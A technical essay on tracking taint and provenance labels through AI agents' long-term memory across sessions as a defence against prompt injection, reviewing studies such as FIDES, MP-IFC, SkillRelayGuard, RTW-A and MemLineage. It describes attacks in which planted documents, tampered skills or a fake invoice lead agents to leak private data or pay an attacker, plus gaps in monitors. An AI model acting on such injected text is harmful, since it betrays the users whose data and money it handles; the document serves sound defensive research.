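A set of past actions does not record their order. Fong proves that some rules need the order, using a policy that permits only two sequences of four actions, a-b-c-d and b-a-d-c. After the first two actions the set is {a, b} either way, but the permitted next action differs. The same problem arises with an office rule that a document may go out only if someone reviewed it after the last edit. The set {edit, review} does not show which came last, so the label would need times or version numbers.

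Enforcing a spending limit requires a running total, and totals stored with memory entries go wrong when sessions branch. Suppose the limit is £500. Monday's session spends £200 and saves a note with that total. On Tuesday, two separate sessions read the note, spend £100 each, and each save a note with a total of £300. On Wednesday, a session reads both of Tuesday's notes. The true total is £400, but adding the two totals gives £600, which is over the limit, and taking the larger gives £300. If a session spends money without saving a note, that spending doesn't appear in any later session's context window.

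The effective window therefore works for rules about influence but not for rules about totals. For a spending limit, the monitor should keep one counter for all sessions, outside the agent's memory. Schneider notes that a rule based on a running sum can require ever more storage, but this counter can stay small because the monitor can stop counting once spending reaches the fixed limit.

### A label that ended with the session

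Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to a label at a session boundary. In the test, three agents prepare financial or healthcare reports and share a database from which they retrieve documents by meaning. The attacker uploads one document, written like a compliance policy, that leads the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that the reports must leave out. The comparison used 22 highly effective documents and five models, for a total of 110 pairs.

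One of the defences was FIDES, the information-flow control system of Costa and colleagues. In the first session, FIDES stopped the attack in 99 of the 101 pairs where the document had any effect. In the second session, the attack succeeded in all 101. Ahad and colleagues report this as the loss of the label in 101 of 110 pairs. In the other nine, the document did no harm in either session, so they are not evidence of protection. The designers of FIDES did not build it to work across sessions. It holds its labels in the session's working state, and no label reached the database in any of the 110 pairs.

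Ahad and colleagues' own defence, Memory-Persistent Information-Flow Control (MP-IFC), makes two changes to the software around the agents. When someone uploads a document from outside, the software stores the label "external" with it in the database. When an agent retrieves a document with this label, the software deletes any phrases it finds that demand a particular field, such as "must include the customer identifier". The label survived in all 110 pairs, and MP-IFC blocked the attack in 107 of them. That count includes nine pairs in which there was nothing to block.

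The label only selects the documents to edit, so the 107 blocks also depend on the deletion step. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can escape the search by rephrasing the demand. The label survived in all 55 further demonstrations, but MP-IFC did not stop every attack. It stopped all 24 attacks on financial reports. On health records, it stopped 13 of 15 attacks on two of the models, one of eight on Mistral-7B and none of eight on gpt-oss-20b. Ahad and colleagues attribute these failures to the agents' own reports from earlier sessions, which had gone back into the database. The two models inferred from the reports' clinical vocabulary that identifiers belonged in a report.

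MP-IFC also does not pass labels on, so if an agent summarises an external document and saves the summary, the summary counts as internal. In the Acme chain, note B would therefore lose its taint even if note A had a label. Keeping a label in storage is easy, and it fixes the failure that Ahad and colleagues found in FIDES. To cover the whole effective window, the monitor must also give each new entry the labels of everything the session had already read.

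### Attacks spread over several sessions

Ordinary work files can serve as memory. In *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition*, Liao, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied agent skills, which are packages of instructions, code and other resources that users install to teach an agent a task. In one of their examples, an attacker has tampered with two skills. The first summarises customer support records and leads the agent to add a field to the summary file that requests an extra upload as a routine follow-up. In a later session, the user asks the agent to submit the summary to the company's portal. The second skill instructs the agent to carry out any pending requests in the file, so the agent also sends a copy to the attacker.

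Liao and colleagues built 270 such cases and ran them on seven models, for a total of 1,890 runs. Between the two sessions they kept the files but discarded the conversation and started a new container. The agent achieved the attacker's aim in 64.7% of runs, ranging from 46.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 77.4% for GPT-5.3-Codex. In 50.2% of runs, the harm came through the intended chain from one session to the next, which makes this figure a better measure of the danger from stored files. In 53.0% of runs the agent both completed the user's task and achieved the attacker's aim, so a user who checked only the result would have noticed nothing.

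Planted false information produced a complete chain in 61.0% of runs, planted instructions in 49.5%, and the remaining type of attack, which involved secrecy, in 40.0%. In one case the user asked the agent to import public records, but the first skill's script also copied private ones into the same database, and in the later session the agent passed everything to a contractor. A trust label would not be enough to express a rule against this. The private records also need a secrecy label that stays with them in the database.

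Unlike an outsider who plants a single email, these attackers also controlled a skill that the agent used in the second session. A monitor that treated third-party skills as untrusted sources would mark that session as tainted even if the file had no label. The rates are therefore weak evidence about cases where the stored file is the only untrusted thing the agent reads.

Liao and colleagues' defence, SkillRelayGuard, uses a language model to work out which skills influenced each file and records this where the agent cannot edit it, as Schneider's account requires. When the agent opens a file in a later session, the defence adds the file's history to the context, and a separate model reviews certain actions before they run. In three agent set-ups, the defence cut the overall attack success rate from 69.5% to 10.9% and raised the completion rate for legitimate tasks from 79.6% to 87.5%. The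 agent can still take an action after the reviewer advises against it, so the defence is not a monitor in the strict sense.

Another approach is to give a model the full history and ask it to find the attack. Azarafrooz built the benchmark CSTM-Bench to test such detectors. Each of its two versions has 54 scenarios, 26 of which contain an attack spread over several sessions. In one attack, the user first asks what data sources exist, then how the configuration files are organised, then what one of them contains. The user next asks the agent to summarise that file, then to encode the summary, and finally to post the encoded copy to an outside address. For the harder version, a language model reworded the suspicious messages to make them look innocent. In 12 of that version's scenarios, according to Azarafrooz, no single session breaks the agent's policy.

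Azarafrooz compared a model that judged each session separately with one that read the complete log. Recall, the share of attacks caught, fell by about half for both on the harder version. The logs fitted easily into the model's context window, so the second model missed attacks in text it had been given. A detector that kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments lost less recall. Azarafrooz describes the results as a first indication, since they come from few scenarios, one family of models and untuned prompts.

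A carried label does not fade in this way, because ordinary code copies it and a taint bit is the same after 500 sessions as after one. In the configuration-file attack, a secrecy label from the third session would still be there in the sixth if the summary and the encoded copy both inherited it. But a label can only help enforce a rule that someone has written in advance. Labels on memory also don't stop what Azarafrooz calls a mosaic attack, in which someone asks hundreds of harmless questions and pieces together a company's structure from the answers. The attacker keeps the notes, so no session's effective window has to include the others. To detect the attack, the monitor would have to keep its own running record of what each person has asked, as with a spending limit.

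### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guideline for developers, makes the session boundary part of the rule. Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

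An agent that needs all three without starting a new session should have human supervision or some other reliable check. Meta describes a new session as one with a fresh context window. The guideline does not mention long-term memory.

Read literally, the rule permits the Acme payment because neither session has all three properties. Monday's session reads an untrusted invoice (A) and saves a note. Tuesday's session has access to the user's bank account (B) and makes a payment (C), but its only inputs are the user's message and the agent's own note. Even if saving the note counts as a change of state, Monday's session has only A and C, which the rule allows, and the note is still there on Tuesday. The rule requires someone to approve the payment only if the note counts as untrustworthy input when the agent reads it, because Tuesday's session then has all three properties.

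Parts of the guideline support this reading. For an internal coding agent with properties B and C, Meta recommends filtering everything that enters the context according to who wrote it. Developers could do the same with memory entries, as long as the agent keeps the record of who wrote what when it rewrites its notes. Meta also allows an agent to switch between permitted combinations during a session if the switch breaks the attacker's path from A through B to C. By that standard, starting a fresh context window breaks the path only if nothing derived from the untrusted input carries over.

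To apply the Rule of Two across sessions, the monitor would mark an entry with A if its effective window includes untrustworthy input, and with B if it includes private data. The monitor would not need to mark entries with C, because an email the agent sent last week does not by itself make today's notes more dangerous to read.

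## Counting a read of a tainted note as a read of its source

The strictest way to treat Tuesday's note is to give loading it the same effect as opening Monday's invoice. Das and colleagues turned this idea into a policy for their email assistant. A monitor gives every session and every memory entry one of two labels, clean or tainted. Sessions start clean, and four rules govern what happens next:

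1. A session becomes tainted when the agent calls a source tool or retrieves a tainted entry.
2. A tainted session stays tainted until it ends.
3. Each entry permanently takes the label that the session has when the agent writes it.
4. The monitor blocks every sink call from a tainted session.

The first rule equates a note with its source, since the monitor responds in the same way to a stranger's email and to an entry written after reading one. If the policy covers payments as well as emails, the Acme example goes as follows:

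| Event | What the monitor does | Session's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: the user asks for the invoice | Nothing | Clean |
| The agent opens the invoice | Taints the session | Tainted |
| The agent saves a note with the account number | Labels the note tainted | Tainted |
| Tuesday: the user asks the agent to pay | Nothing | Clean |
| The application loads the note | Taints the session | Tainted |
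| The agent tries to pay | Blocks the payment | Tainted |

Without the second rule, an hour of harmless conversation between opening the invoice and saving the note on Monday might restore the session's clean label, and the note would then be labeled clean too.

Das and colleagues prove by contradiction that an attack spread over two sessions can't succeed under these rules. Suppose the agent sends the money on Tuesday because of what the attacker wrote. The monitor allowed the payment, so Tuesday's session was clean. But the attacker's content can only have reached Tuesday's context through the note. The agent wrote that note after opening the invoice, when Monday's session was already tainted, so the note is tainted, and retrieving it tainted Tuesday's session. This contradicts the earlier conclusion that Tuesday's session was clean.

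The same reasoning covers longer chains, such as the one from Monday's invoice to Friday's payment. The proof does not depend on how the model behaves, but it covers only the tools on the list of sinks. A tainted session can still tell the user the wrong account number, and the user may then make the payment by hand.

Das and colleagues present the policy as a standard principle applied to memory. *ClawMMU* (2026) describes a memory system with a similar rule and traces that rule to Biba's low-water-mark policy of 1977. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the policy to the model itself, which is not allowed to authorise an important action once it has read untrusted data.

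### Rewording and other escape routes

Language models rarely copy text exactly. The survey *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) identifies this as a reason information-flow control is hard to apply to agents, because labels can get lost when a model paraphrases, combines and rewrites its inputs. If a monitor attached taint to particular strings, the agent could accidentally remove the taint, for example by writing an account number in words.

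The four rules avoid the problem because the monitor records only that the agent wrote an entry after the session became tainted, without examining the text. A summary, a translation and an encoded copy therefore all get the same label, as does an unrelated note about the user's taste in restaurants.

Das and colleagues state that this guarantee assumes complete propagation of taint, so the monitor must track every read and write. They leave two problems open: an agent that launders tainted content into an untainted write, and covert channels through tool arguments. In the first case, the agent could put the account number in a calendar reminder. If the monitor doesn't treat the calendar as memory, the number comes back later with no label. In the second, the agent could put private data into a web search if the monitor doesn't list searches as sinks.

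The third rule has a less obvious gap when a memory system rewrites its own entries, as Mem0 does. During a clean session, Mem0 might merge something the user has just said with a tainted fact that the agent itself never retrieved. Applied literally, the rule would give the merged entry the session's clean label, so the monitor has to count the memory system's own lookups as reads.

Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can also remove a label. *ClawMMU* notes that agents, unlike the older systems that used such labels, can return to a saved checkpoint. If an administrator marks a supplier's notes as tainted on Wednesday and the agent then returns to Tuesday's checkpoint, the notes may come back with their old labels.

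Even a correct policy can fail because of a programming error. In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark of Das and colleagues on seven more models. On GLM-5, with the policy switched on, two of 20 attacks succeeded with the explicit list and two of 20 with Mem0. The benchmark's code kept the session's label in two places. The tool for searching emails updated one, and the tool for sending emails checked the other. All four successful attacks exploited this mismatch, although it is unclear from the logs whether a stored memory or the search result itself prompted the email. Two other models had a 5% attack success rate with Mem0 under the same policy. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the GLM-5 failures expose a fault in the enforcement and do not disprove the guarantee.

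### Is a note as dangerous as its source?

The main argument for treating a read of a tainted note as a read of its source is that nobody can reliably tell which notes are safe. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, use a similarly cautious definition, which assumes that any untrusted text in the context has contaminated the model. Their reason is that whether a piece of text materially influences a model's later decisions is undecidable in general.

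A note can also be more dangerous than its source. Das and colleagues point out that remembered text appears in the system prompt, which models trust far more than tool results, so a remembered email bypasses defences built for tool results. Pulipaka and colleagues reconstructed the prompts of several consumer assistants for their tests. In their version of Claude's prompt, memories appear in the main system message as the assistant's own earlier observations, although the prompt also tells the model to treat them as potentially adversarial.

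The evidence on how much the position matters is mixed. Zha and Wang tested attacks hidden in files that three agent frameworks load automatically. Models obeyed the attacks more often when the file was placed in the user's turn than in the system prompt. They suggest that models treat the user's turn as a direct command and give more weight to recent text. They describe the success rates only as "high" and "lower", without giving figures. Their finding weakens the idea that the system prompt is the most dangerous place for a memory. However, they did not compare either position with a tool result, so a memory in the system prompt may still carry more weight than the original email did.

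Rewriting untrusted content in the agent's own words may add to the danger wherever the note appears. An email from an unknown address gives the model some reason for suspicion, which is lost when the agent's note reads only "Acme's account number is 12345678". Ye and colleagues found that models judge who is speaking partly by style, which suggests that this change of voice matters.

But many notes from tainted sessions are harmless. A note that the invoice is due on Friday may be wrong, but it can't redirect the money. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) gives some evidence that the risk depends heavily on a note's content. In a follow-up experiment with GPT-5.6-sol and Haiku 4.5, each agent read an attack in one session and stored its own version of what it had read. In 17 runs, the memory contained a plain instruction to forward material to the attacker's address, and 11 of these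 runs leaked data. None of the other 23 runs leaked data. In those runs, the memory contained a warning or a request to verify the instruction, or it didn't mention the address.

All 40 runs had read the same kind of untrusted text, so a rule based only on exposure would have treated them identically. The result is only an association, since the researchers planned the experiment after seeing earlier results and sorted the memories with a keyword search. Attackers could also evade a monitor that relied on such a search by avoiding the keywords. The experiment gives stronger evidence that the strict rule restricts many harmless sessions than that reading the notes would make it safe to relax the rule.

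A user's check of the note is a stronger reason to treat it differently from its source. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, the agent can ask the user to endorse untrusted data before reading it. If the user endorses an email containing ten tasks, the agent can carry out all ten. Without the endorsement, reading the email taints the session, and the user has to approve each task separately.

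Jiang and colleagues apply endorsement to memory. Their system shows the user the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction, and a confirmation covers only that value with that tool. In the Acme example, the user would see the account number before the payment and could compare it with an earlier bill. But endorsement records only that the user accepted the value, which may still be false, so a user who confirms it without looking authorises the attacker's number. The confirmation also has no time limit and isn't tied to the task, so the agent could use the number with the same tool next month without asking again.

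### Four defences and what they break

Das and colleagues compared the four-rule policy with three simpler defences. One stores only the user's own messages. Another blocks the agent from writing to memory for the rest of a session once it has called a source tool. The last cuts every entry to 80 characters, so that an attacker's text is likely to lose either its trigger or its instruction.

They measured the cost with seven kinds of ordinary task:

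- recalling a fact the user gave in an earlier session
- recalling a fact after about a million tokens of other material
- recalling the assistant's own earlier suggestions
- reading the inbox, then later recalling something from that session
- replying to an email with content the user supplies in full
- replying with facts stored during a session that read the inbox
- replying with a mixture of inbox content and facts from an earlier session

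The results below are for Gemini 3.1 Pro with two types of memory. The attack success rate was measured after 100 harmless sessions, and the two means show how often, on average, the assistant completed the seven kinds of task.

| Defence | Chunks: attack success | Chunks: arithmetic mean | Chunks: harmonic mean | Mem0: attack success | Mem0: arithmetic mean | Mem0: harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
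| None | 85% | 99% | 99% | 80% | 94% | 93% |
| User messages only | 5% | 89% | 70% | 10% | 76% | 50% |
| No writes after untrusted reads | 5% | 71% | 0% | 5% | 66% | 0% |
| 80-character entries | 30% | 89% | 88% | 20% | 79% | 64% |
| Four-rule policy | 0% | 71% | 0% | 0% | 65% | 0% |

The four-rule policy was the only defence that stopped every attack on both models and all types of memory. Shortening the entries was the weakest defence. The attack on Gemini's explicit list succeeded 85% of the time with or without the length limit, because the automated search found attack texts short enough to fit.

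The harmonic mean explains why a policy with a respectable average can still be unusable. For seven success rates x₁ to x₇, the two means are:

arithmetic mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₇) / 7
harmonic mean = 7 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₇)

Das and colleagues report that the four-rule policy reduced the success rate to zero on two of the seven kinds of task, replying with content the user supplies and replying with facts stored during a session that read the inbox. If the other five work perfectly, the arithmetic mean is 5/7, or 71%, which matches the result for conversation chunks. The harmonic mean is much lower because a success rate close to zero has a very large reciprocal. If the two failing tasks worked 1% of the time, the reciprocals would add up to 5 + 200, and the harmonic mean would be 7/205, or about 3%. If any success rate is exactly zero, the harmonic mean is zero by convention.

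A harmonic mean of zero therefore shows that the agent scored zero on at least one kind of task. It doesn't show how many kinds failed, or whether the defence caused the failure. With recent conversation text as its memory and no defence, Gemini had a harmonic mean of zero, although its arithmetic mean was 86%, or about six-sevenths. The failed task was probably recall after a million tokens, since this type of memory drops old material.

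The policy should also block replies that mix inbox content with older facts, because they require both reading the inbox and sending an email. Three kinds of task would then score zero, and the arithmetic mean could not exceed 57%. The reported mean is 71%, which suggests that the agent still completed most of these replies. The error in the email search tool is one possible explanation. If that is the cause, a correct version of the policy would reduce task completion more than the table shows.

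Each of the other defences impairs different tasks. When memory held only user messages, Gemini's success at recalling its own suggestions from conversation chunks fell from 95% to 25%, and GPT-5-mini's fell from 100% to zero. With Mem0, however, the same defence raised two of Gemini's email-reply scores by 42 percentage points, apparently because the memory contained less clutter. Blocking memory writes after an untrusted read prevented both kinds of task that depend on remembering a session with the inbox.

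The averages weight all seven kinds of task equally, which few users would, so Das and colleagues also weighted the tasks for three types of user. Conversation chunks gave the best trade-offs for all three. Blocking writes after untrusted reads was the best defence for people who mostly use the assistant to remember things, and storing only user messages was best for those who mostly use it for email. The four-rule policy suits an agent that never needs to send anything after reading untrusted text.

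Jiang and colleagues' reruns confirm how serious the policy's drawbacks are. With the policy on, the harmonic mean was zero for all seven models and every type of memory, and the arithmetic mean ranged from 15% to 67%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 leaked nothing even without a defence, so for them the policy had drawbacks and no measurable benefit. However, the absence of leaks is weak evidence that these two models are safe, because an attack that works 10% of the time would fail in all of 20 cases about one time in eight.

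All the benchmark's attacks use a stored instruction to send private data to the attacker. The defences would rank differently in the Acme case. The account number fits easily into 80 characters, so keeping entries short would offer no protection. The two defences that keep the invoice out of memory would stop the agent from writing the note, but the agent might open the invoice again on Tuesday and pay using the account number there. Das and colleagues intend these defences to work alongside others that deal with tool results. Of the four defences, only the four-rule policy blocks the payment whether the account number comes from the note or the invoice.

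### How taint spreads

The four-rule policy is likely to become more restrictive the longer someone uses the agent. Suppose that 5% of the entries in memory are tainted and that each entry the application retrieves is an independent draw. The chance that a session retrieves at least one tainted entry is then:

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

Here k is the number of entries retrieved. The conversation-chunk memory in Das and colleagues' assistant retrieves eight entries at each turn, which gives 34% for a single turn. Mem0 retrieves ten, which gives 40%. Over five turns with fresh draws of eight, the figure would be 87%.

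Everything the agent writes later in those sessions is tainted too. Suppose a memory has 1,000 entries, 50 of them tainted, and the agent adds another 1,000 without opening an email or a web page. If each session retrieves eight entries before it writes anything, at least 34% of the new entries will be tainted. The tainted share of the whole memory rises from 5% to at least 19%, and the chance that the next session becomes tainted rises to 82%.

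On these assumptions, the share of tainted entries keeps growing towards 100% if sessions retrieve more than one entry. Deleting the oldest entries doesn't help, because newer ones are more often tainted. An explicit list is even worse, because the application loads all of it every time. One tainted entry then taints every later session until someone removes it, and in those sessions the assistant can't send email without manual approval.

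In a real memory, however, a search returns entries on related subjects, and entries from the same tainted session are likely to return together. In the extreme case, where all eight entries always come from the same session, only 5% of retrievals would include a tainted one. How far the taint spreads therefore depends on how closely untrusted material is tied to particular topics. Most sessions may stay clean for a user who only occasionally asks about invoices, but probably not for someone who works mainly with incoming email. None of the benchmark's seven kinds of task measures this build-up.

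According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding*, treating all derived content as untrusted would be safer but could prevent much of an agent's useful work. The calculation suggests that loading tainted notes the task does not need is a bigger problem than blocking sinks.

### Keeping tainted notes out of the context

RTW-A, Zha and Wang's defence against worms, addresses this problem. A worm is text that gets an agent to store it and pass it on to other agents. Zha and Wang's attacks relied on files that an agent framework loads on a schedule, so the attacker's text returned without any action by the user.

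RTW-A distinguishes two ways of reading a file. In an exposed read, the text reaches the model or another component that can act on it. In an opaque read, an ordinary program examines the file and returns only a limited result, such as an error code or confirmation that the format is valid. RTW-A always allows opaque reads of tainted files, but it refuses exposed reads of them while the agent can still take high-risk actions.

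Agents have to read some untrusted content, because users want them to open emails and web pages. After that, the system marks the model as contaminated and restricts its high-risk abilities. The agent can still summarise, classify, extract information and write ordinary files, which the system labels tainted. It can't send messages, run shell commands, change permissions or write to trusted memory unless a policy or a person approves the action. The restriction lasts until the context is reset or a process outside the model clears the data.

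The rules for long-term memory do the most to limit the spread. Notes that the agent writes go into a store of candidates, which the system never loads automatically. A candidate moves to trusted memory only if it meets five conditions:

- it fits a fixed format
- it comes from a permitted source
- it applies within a permitted scope
- it carries no more than a set level of authority
- it expires within a set time

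The model can propose a candidate but can't approve it. Free-form instructions for the future and rules about using tools fail the format check.

In the Acme example, Monday's note would stay among the candidates. If the user asks for a recipe on Tuesday, the note doesn't load and the session stays clean. If the user asks the agent to pay the invoice, the agent can read the note only after giving up the ability to pay, so the payment needs approval. The four-rule policy would also block the payment, but if the application loaded the note automatically, the note would taint the recipe session too.

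RTW-A is less restrictive mainly because fewer sessions become tainted. Within a tainted session it is in some ways stricter, because its list of high-risk actions is much longer than the three email tools that Das and colleagues block. It also leaves part of the problem to the check on candidates, which limits the kind of content a note can contain but doesn't establish that the content is true. An account number fits a fixed format, so if the developer lists supplier invoices as a permitted source, the attacker's number could enter trusted memory.

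Zha and Wang prove that no worm can complete the sequence of tainted write, exposed read and high-risk action under RTW-A. They assume that the system controls every exposed read and every high-risk action, and that labels are attached to the file, not its name, since otherwise the agent could remove a label by renaming the file. They tested the defence on one framework and report that it blocked all their attacks without disrupting legitimate work. They give no task completion rates, so nobody can yet compare its effect on task completion with that of the four-rule policy.

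### Graded labels

Another way to reduce the drawbacks is to replace the two labels with a scale. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes the same difficulty and calls it label explosion. If a model's output always takes the labels of all its inputs, every piece of data soon has every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. The paper proposes three lines of research.

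The first is to record how much information an output carries about each labelled input, an approach called quantitative information flow. A note that gives only the day of the week the Acme invoice is due carries at most log₂ 7 (about 2.8) bits of information about the invoice. A note that gives an eight-digit account number carries up to 26.6 bits. A monitor could then allow a payment after the agent reads the first note and block it after the agent reads the second. But the amount of information is an imperfect guide to harm. A note that records whether the invoice is genuine carries a single bit, yet that bit may determine whether the agent pays.

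The second proposal is to measure influence by removing or altering an input, running the model again and seeing how its actions change. If changing the account number in Monday's note changes where Tuesday's payment goes, the note influenced the payment. However, these tests require extra model runs and can miss an influence that has more than one source. If two notes contain the same account number, removing either one leaves the payment unchanged, so testing one note at a time would show no influence from either. Testing every combination of eight notes would take 256 runs.

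The third is to examine the model's internal workings and build a simpler substitute on which ordinary information-flow control would work. All three are still research directions, and the paper reports no tests of them on agents. A monitor using graded labels would also need a threshold below which it allows an action, and attackers could try to write text that falls just under it. Das and colleagues' proof has no such threshold, because any contact with untrusted content gives an entry the full label.

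## Provenance tags and records of what each note was derived from

If the agent writes two notes after opening the invoice, one about the user's preference for PDF reports and one containing an attacker's account number, the four-rule policy gives both the same label. To tell them apart, a monitor needs a record of what each note came from, which can be stored in a provenance tag on the entry. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, argues that an entry's level of trust should depend on whether it came from the user, a tool, another agent or the agent's own reflections.

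*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) gives a detailed design for such a tag. Each entry in the MemLineage system has an identifier, its text, a random number that makes the entry unique, and the fields below. The weights in the example are invented.

| Field | What it records | Monday's note on the Acme invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | The user, an agent, a tool or an outside party | The agent |
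| Source hash | A fingerprint of the original data | The invoice's fingerprint |
| Context hash | A fingerprint of the prompt when the agent wrote the entry | The fingerprint of Monday's prompt |
| Trust level | 0 trusted, 1 derived from trusted, 2 derived from untrusted, 3 external | 3 |
| Parents | Earlier entries that may have influenced this one | The user's request and the stored invoice |
| Weights | The estimated influence of each parent, from 0 to 1 | 0.6 and 0.8 |
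| Time | When the agent wrote the entry | Monday, 10:14 |
| Signature | A cryptographic signature over all the other fields | Made with the agent's key |

The writer and the source need separate fields because the agent wrote the note but the supplier's invoice provided the account number. The source field needs more than a tool's name because a reliable email tool can still return a message from a stranger. Ouyang and Hou therefore treat the results of audited tools as only semi-trusted. The hashes help investigators because anyone who still has the invoice can confirm that it is the one behind the note. Changing one character of the invoice would give a different hash. Nobody can recover the invoice from the hash alone.

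The model can't be responsible for filling in the tag. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that a tag must depend on the channel through which the text arrived, and that a trusted component outside the model must check it. If the software judged the origin from the text itself, an attacker could write text that looked like the user's. In MemLineage, when the agent saves an entry, ordinary software records the entry's parents and works out its trust level, although a language model may estimate the weights.

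A note with an accurate tag can still be false or out of date. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on memory in multi-agent systems, gives the example of a genuine booking confirmation that remains traceable after someone cancels the booking. TRACE therefore stores a period of validity with each statement and records later events that overturn the statement separately from its source. By contrast, MemLineage's time field shows only when the agent wrote the note.

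A tag also doesn't determine what the agent may do with the entry. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) distinguish permission to store an item from its authority to influence a later decision. On this view, the agent may keep Monday's note, but the monitor needs another rule to decide whether the note can justify Tuesday's payment.

### What signatures and logs prove

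In MemLineage, every party allowed to write to memory has a private key for signing entries and a public key for verifying those signatures. The public keys are stored in a register on the host computer. When the agent retrieves an entry, the software first checks its signature and discards the entry if the check fails.

A valid signature proves that the entry came from the holder of a registered key and that nobody has altered it since. Because the signature covers the trust level and the parents, an attacker who gets into the database can't change a trust level from 3 to 0 without invalidating the signature. Attacks that write directly to the store, as AgentPoison does, therefore fail unless the attacker has a key. The key register also needs protection, so Ouyang and Hou made it refuse a second registration under an existing name. Otherwise, someone could attach an attacker's key to a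 trusted writer.

Signatures don't reveal a missing entry, so MemLineage also keeps an append-only log. The log's design comes from Certificate Transparency, a public system for recording website certificates. The software hashes each entry's identifier and signature, then hashes the results in pairs and repeats the pairing until one value, the root, remains. Changing or removing any entry changes the root. To prove that an entry belongs to a log of 1,024 entries, the software needs only ten other hashes, one for each level of pairing. Deleting an entry adds a marker with the reason to the log and leaves the original hash in place.

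These checks take little time. In Ouyang and Hou's measurements, writing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds and checking eight retrieved entries took about 0.7, while a call to a language model takes hundreds of milliseconds. The time to produce a log proof rose from 16 to 299 microseconds as the log grew from 16 to 256 entries. That is roughly in proportion to the log's length, although Ouyang and Hou say the time grows with the logarithm of the length. The delay might become noticeable in an agent with a very large memory.

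None of this stops laundering. When the agent summarises the tampered invoice, the software signs the summary with the agent's key, because the agent did write it. The signature is valid and the log contains the entry, but the account number still belongs to the attacker. Bhattarai and Vu describe the same process for scientific claims. An idea may appear as speculation in a document and then as fact in a summary, and later analyses and recommendations may build on it without mentioning the original doubt. A signature at each stage would show who wrote each version, but not how the speculation came to be treated as fact.

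### Stores, files, entries and claims

The finer the label, the more the monitor has to know about how the agent produced the text:

| What has its own label | What Monday's invoice taints | What the monitor has to know |
|---|---|---|
| The whole store | Every memory | Whether anything untrusted ever entered the store |
| A file | Every note in the same file | Which files the agent wrote to after the invoice arrived |
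| An entry | Notes that derive from the invoice | Which sources influenced each entry |
| A claim | The account number, but not a payment date that the user supplied | Which source lies behind each part of a sentence |

TaintDroid, which Enck et al. (2014) built to track private data on Android phones, keeps one tag for each file, made up of markings such as "location" or "phone number". It updates the tag when an app writes to the file and copies the tag to anything an app reads from the file. So if an app saves the user's location and a weather forecast in the same file, the forecast gets the "location" marking when an app reads it back.

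Enck et al. accept such false positives in exchange for speed and lower memory use. For messages between apps, they also tried recording the start and length of each tainted stretch instead of tagging the whole message. This was more precise but slower, and in their experiments whole-message tags had caused false positives only for the number that identifies a mobile subscriber. Coarse labels do little harm when the things that share a label mostly have the same origin, which is often not true of an agent's notes.

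TaintDroid lets apps add markings but not remove them, since an untrusted app could otherwise clear its own. An equivalent rule would let an agent mark a note as less trustworthy than the software had judged it, but never as more trustworthy.

The other precedent is the Mark of the Web, which Windows attaches to files from the internet. In Microsoft's specification, the mark is two lines of text in a hidden stream beside the file's contents, and the second line gives the number of a security zone, which is 3 for the internet. Red Canary's *Mark of the Web Bypass* shows that the stream can also hold the address of the download and of the page that linked to it. Microsoft Office opens marked documents in a protected mode, and Windows checks marked programs against a list of known ones before running them.

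Attackers get round the mark that Windows puts on downloaded files by hiding a harmful file inside an archive or a disk image. According to MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods, Windows marks the container, but the files inside may not inherit the mark when they are extracted and can then run as if they were local. Several hacking groups have used this technique. Software makers failed to carry the mark across even though unpacking an archive leaves the files unchanged, which makes it a much simpler operation than summarising a document.

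Agents' notes files are harder still, because they often have more than one author. Suppose the user has written "pay suppliers on Fridays" in a file and the agent has added Acme's account number from the invoice. If the whole file has one label, the monitor must either treat the user's instruction as untrusted or treat the attacker's number as trusted. The monitor could label each line separately, which would work as long as the agent only added lines. But agents also rewrite their notes. If the agent merges the two lines into "pay Acme on Fridays, account 12345678", the new line matches neither of the old ones, and the monitor has to work out where each part came from. Claude Code solves part of the problem by keeping the user's instructions and the agent's own notes in separate files, but the agent's file can still mix what the user said with text from a web page.

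Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTKERNEL*, propose a method for labelling entries one at a time. Their example is a session that contains a user preference (trusted and public), a private email (trusted and secret) and an excerpt from a web page (untrusted and public). Joining the labels gives "untrusted and secret", so under session-level tracking everything the agent saved would get that label, even the preference. AgentKernel's memory software would instead proceed as follows:

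1. Split the conversation into segments with known sources.
2. Extract candidate memories.
3. Find the segments that support each candidate.
4. Search for the least restrictive label that still supports the candidate, allowing for a set loss of usefulness.
5. Keep more than one label if none of them is less restrictive than the others.

The last step matters when a memory could be derived from different sources. If the email and the web page both give a flight time, deriving the memory from the email makes it trusted but secret, while deriving it from the web page makes it public but untrusted, and neither label is lower than the other.

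The labels are only as accurate as the first step. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can write text that blurs the boundary between trusted and untrusted segments, so that a memory is labelled as more trustworthy than it is. Session-level taint rules out this error, but they accept the risk because it makes too much of the memory unusable. They rely on separate limits on each tool as a second line of defence. Limits on files and network connections wouldn't prevent a payment to the wrong account through a tool with permission to make payments. Zou and colleagues support the design with a security argument, not measurements.

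Another problem with the third step is that the segments that support a memory may not be the ones that led the agent to save it. A web page could contain a hidden instruction to remember a particular passage from the private email. Only the email would support the resulting memory, even though the attacker chose what the memory contains.

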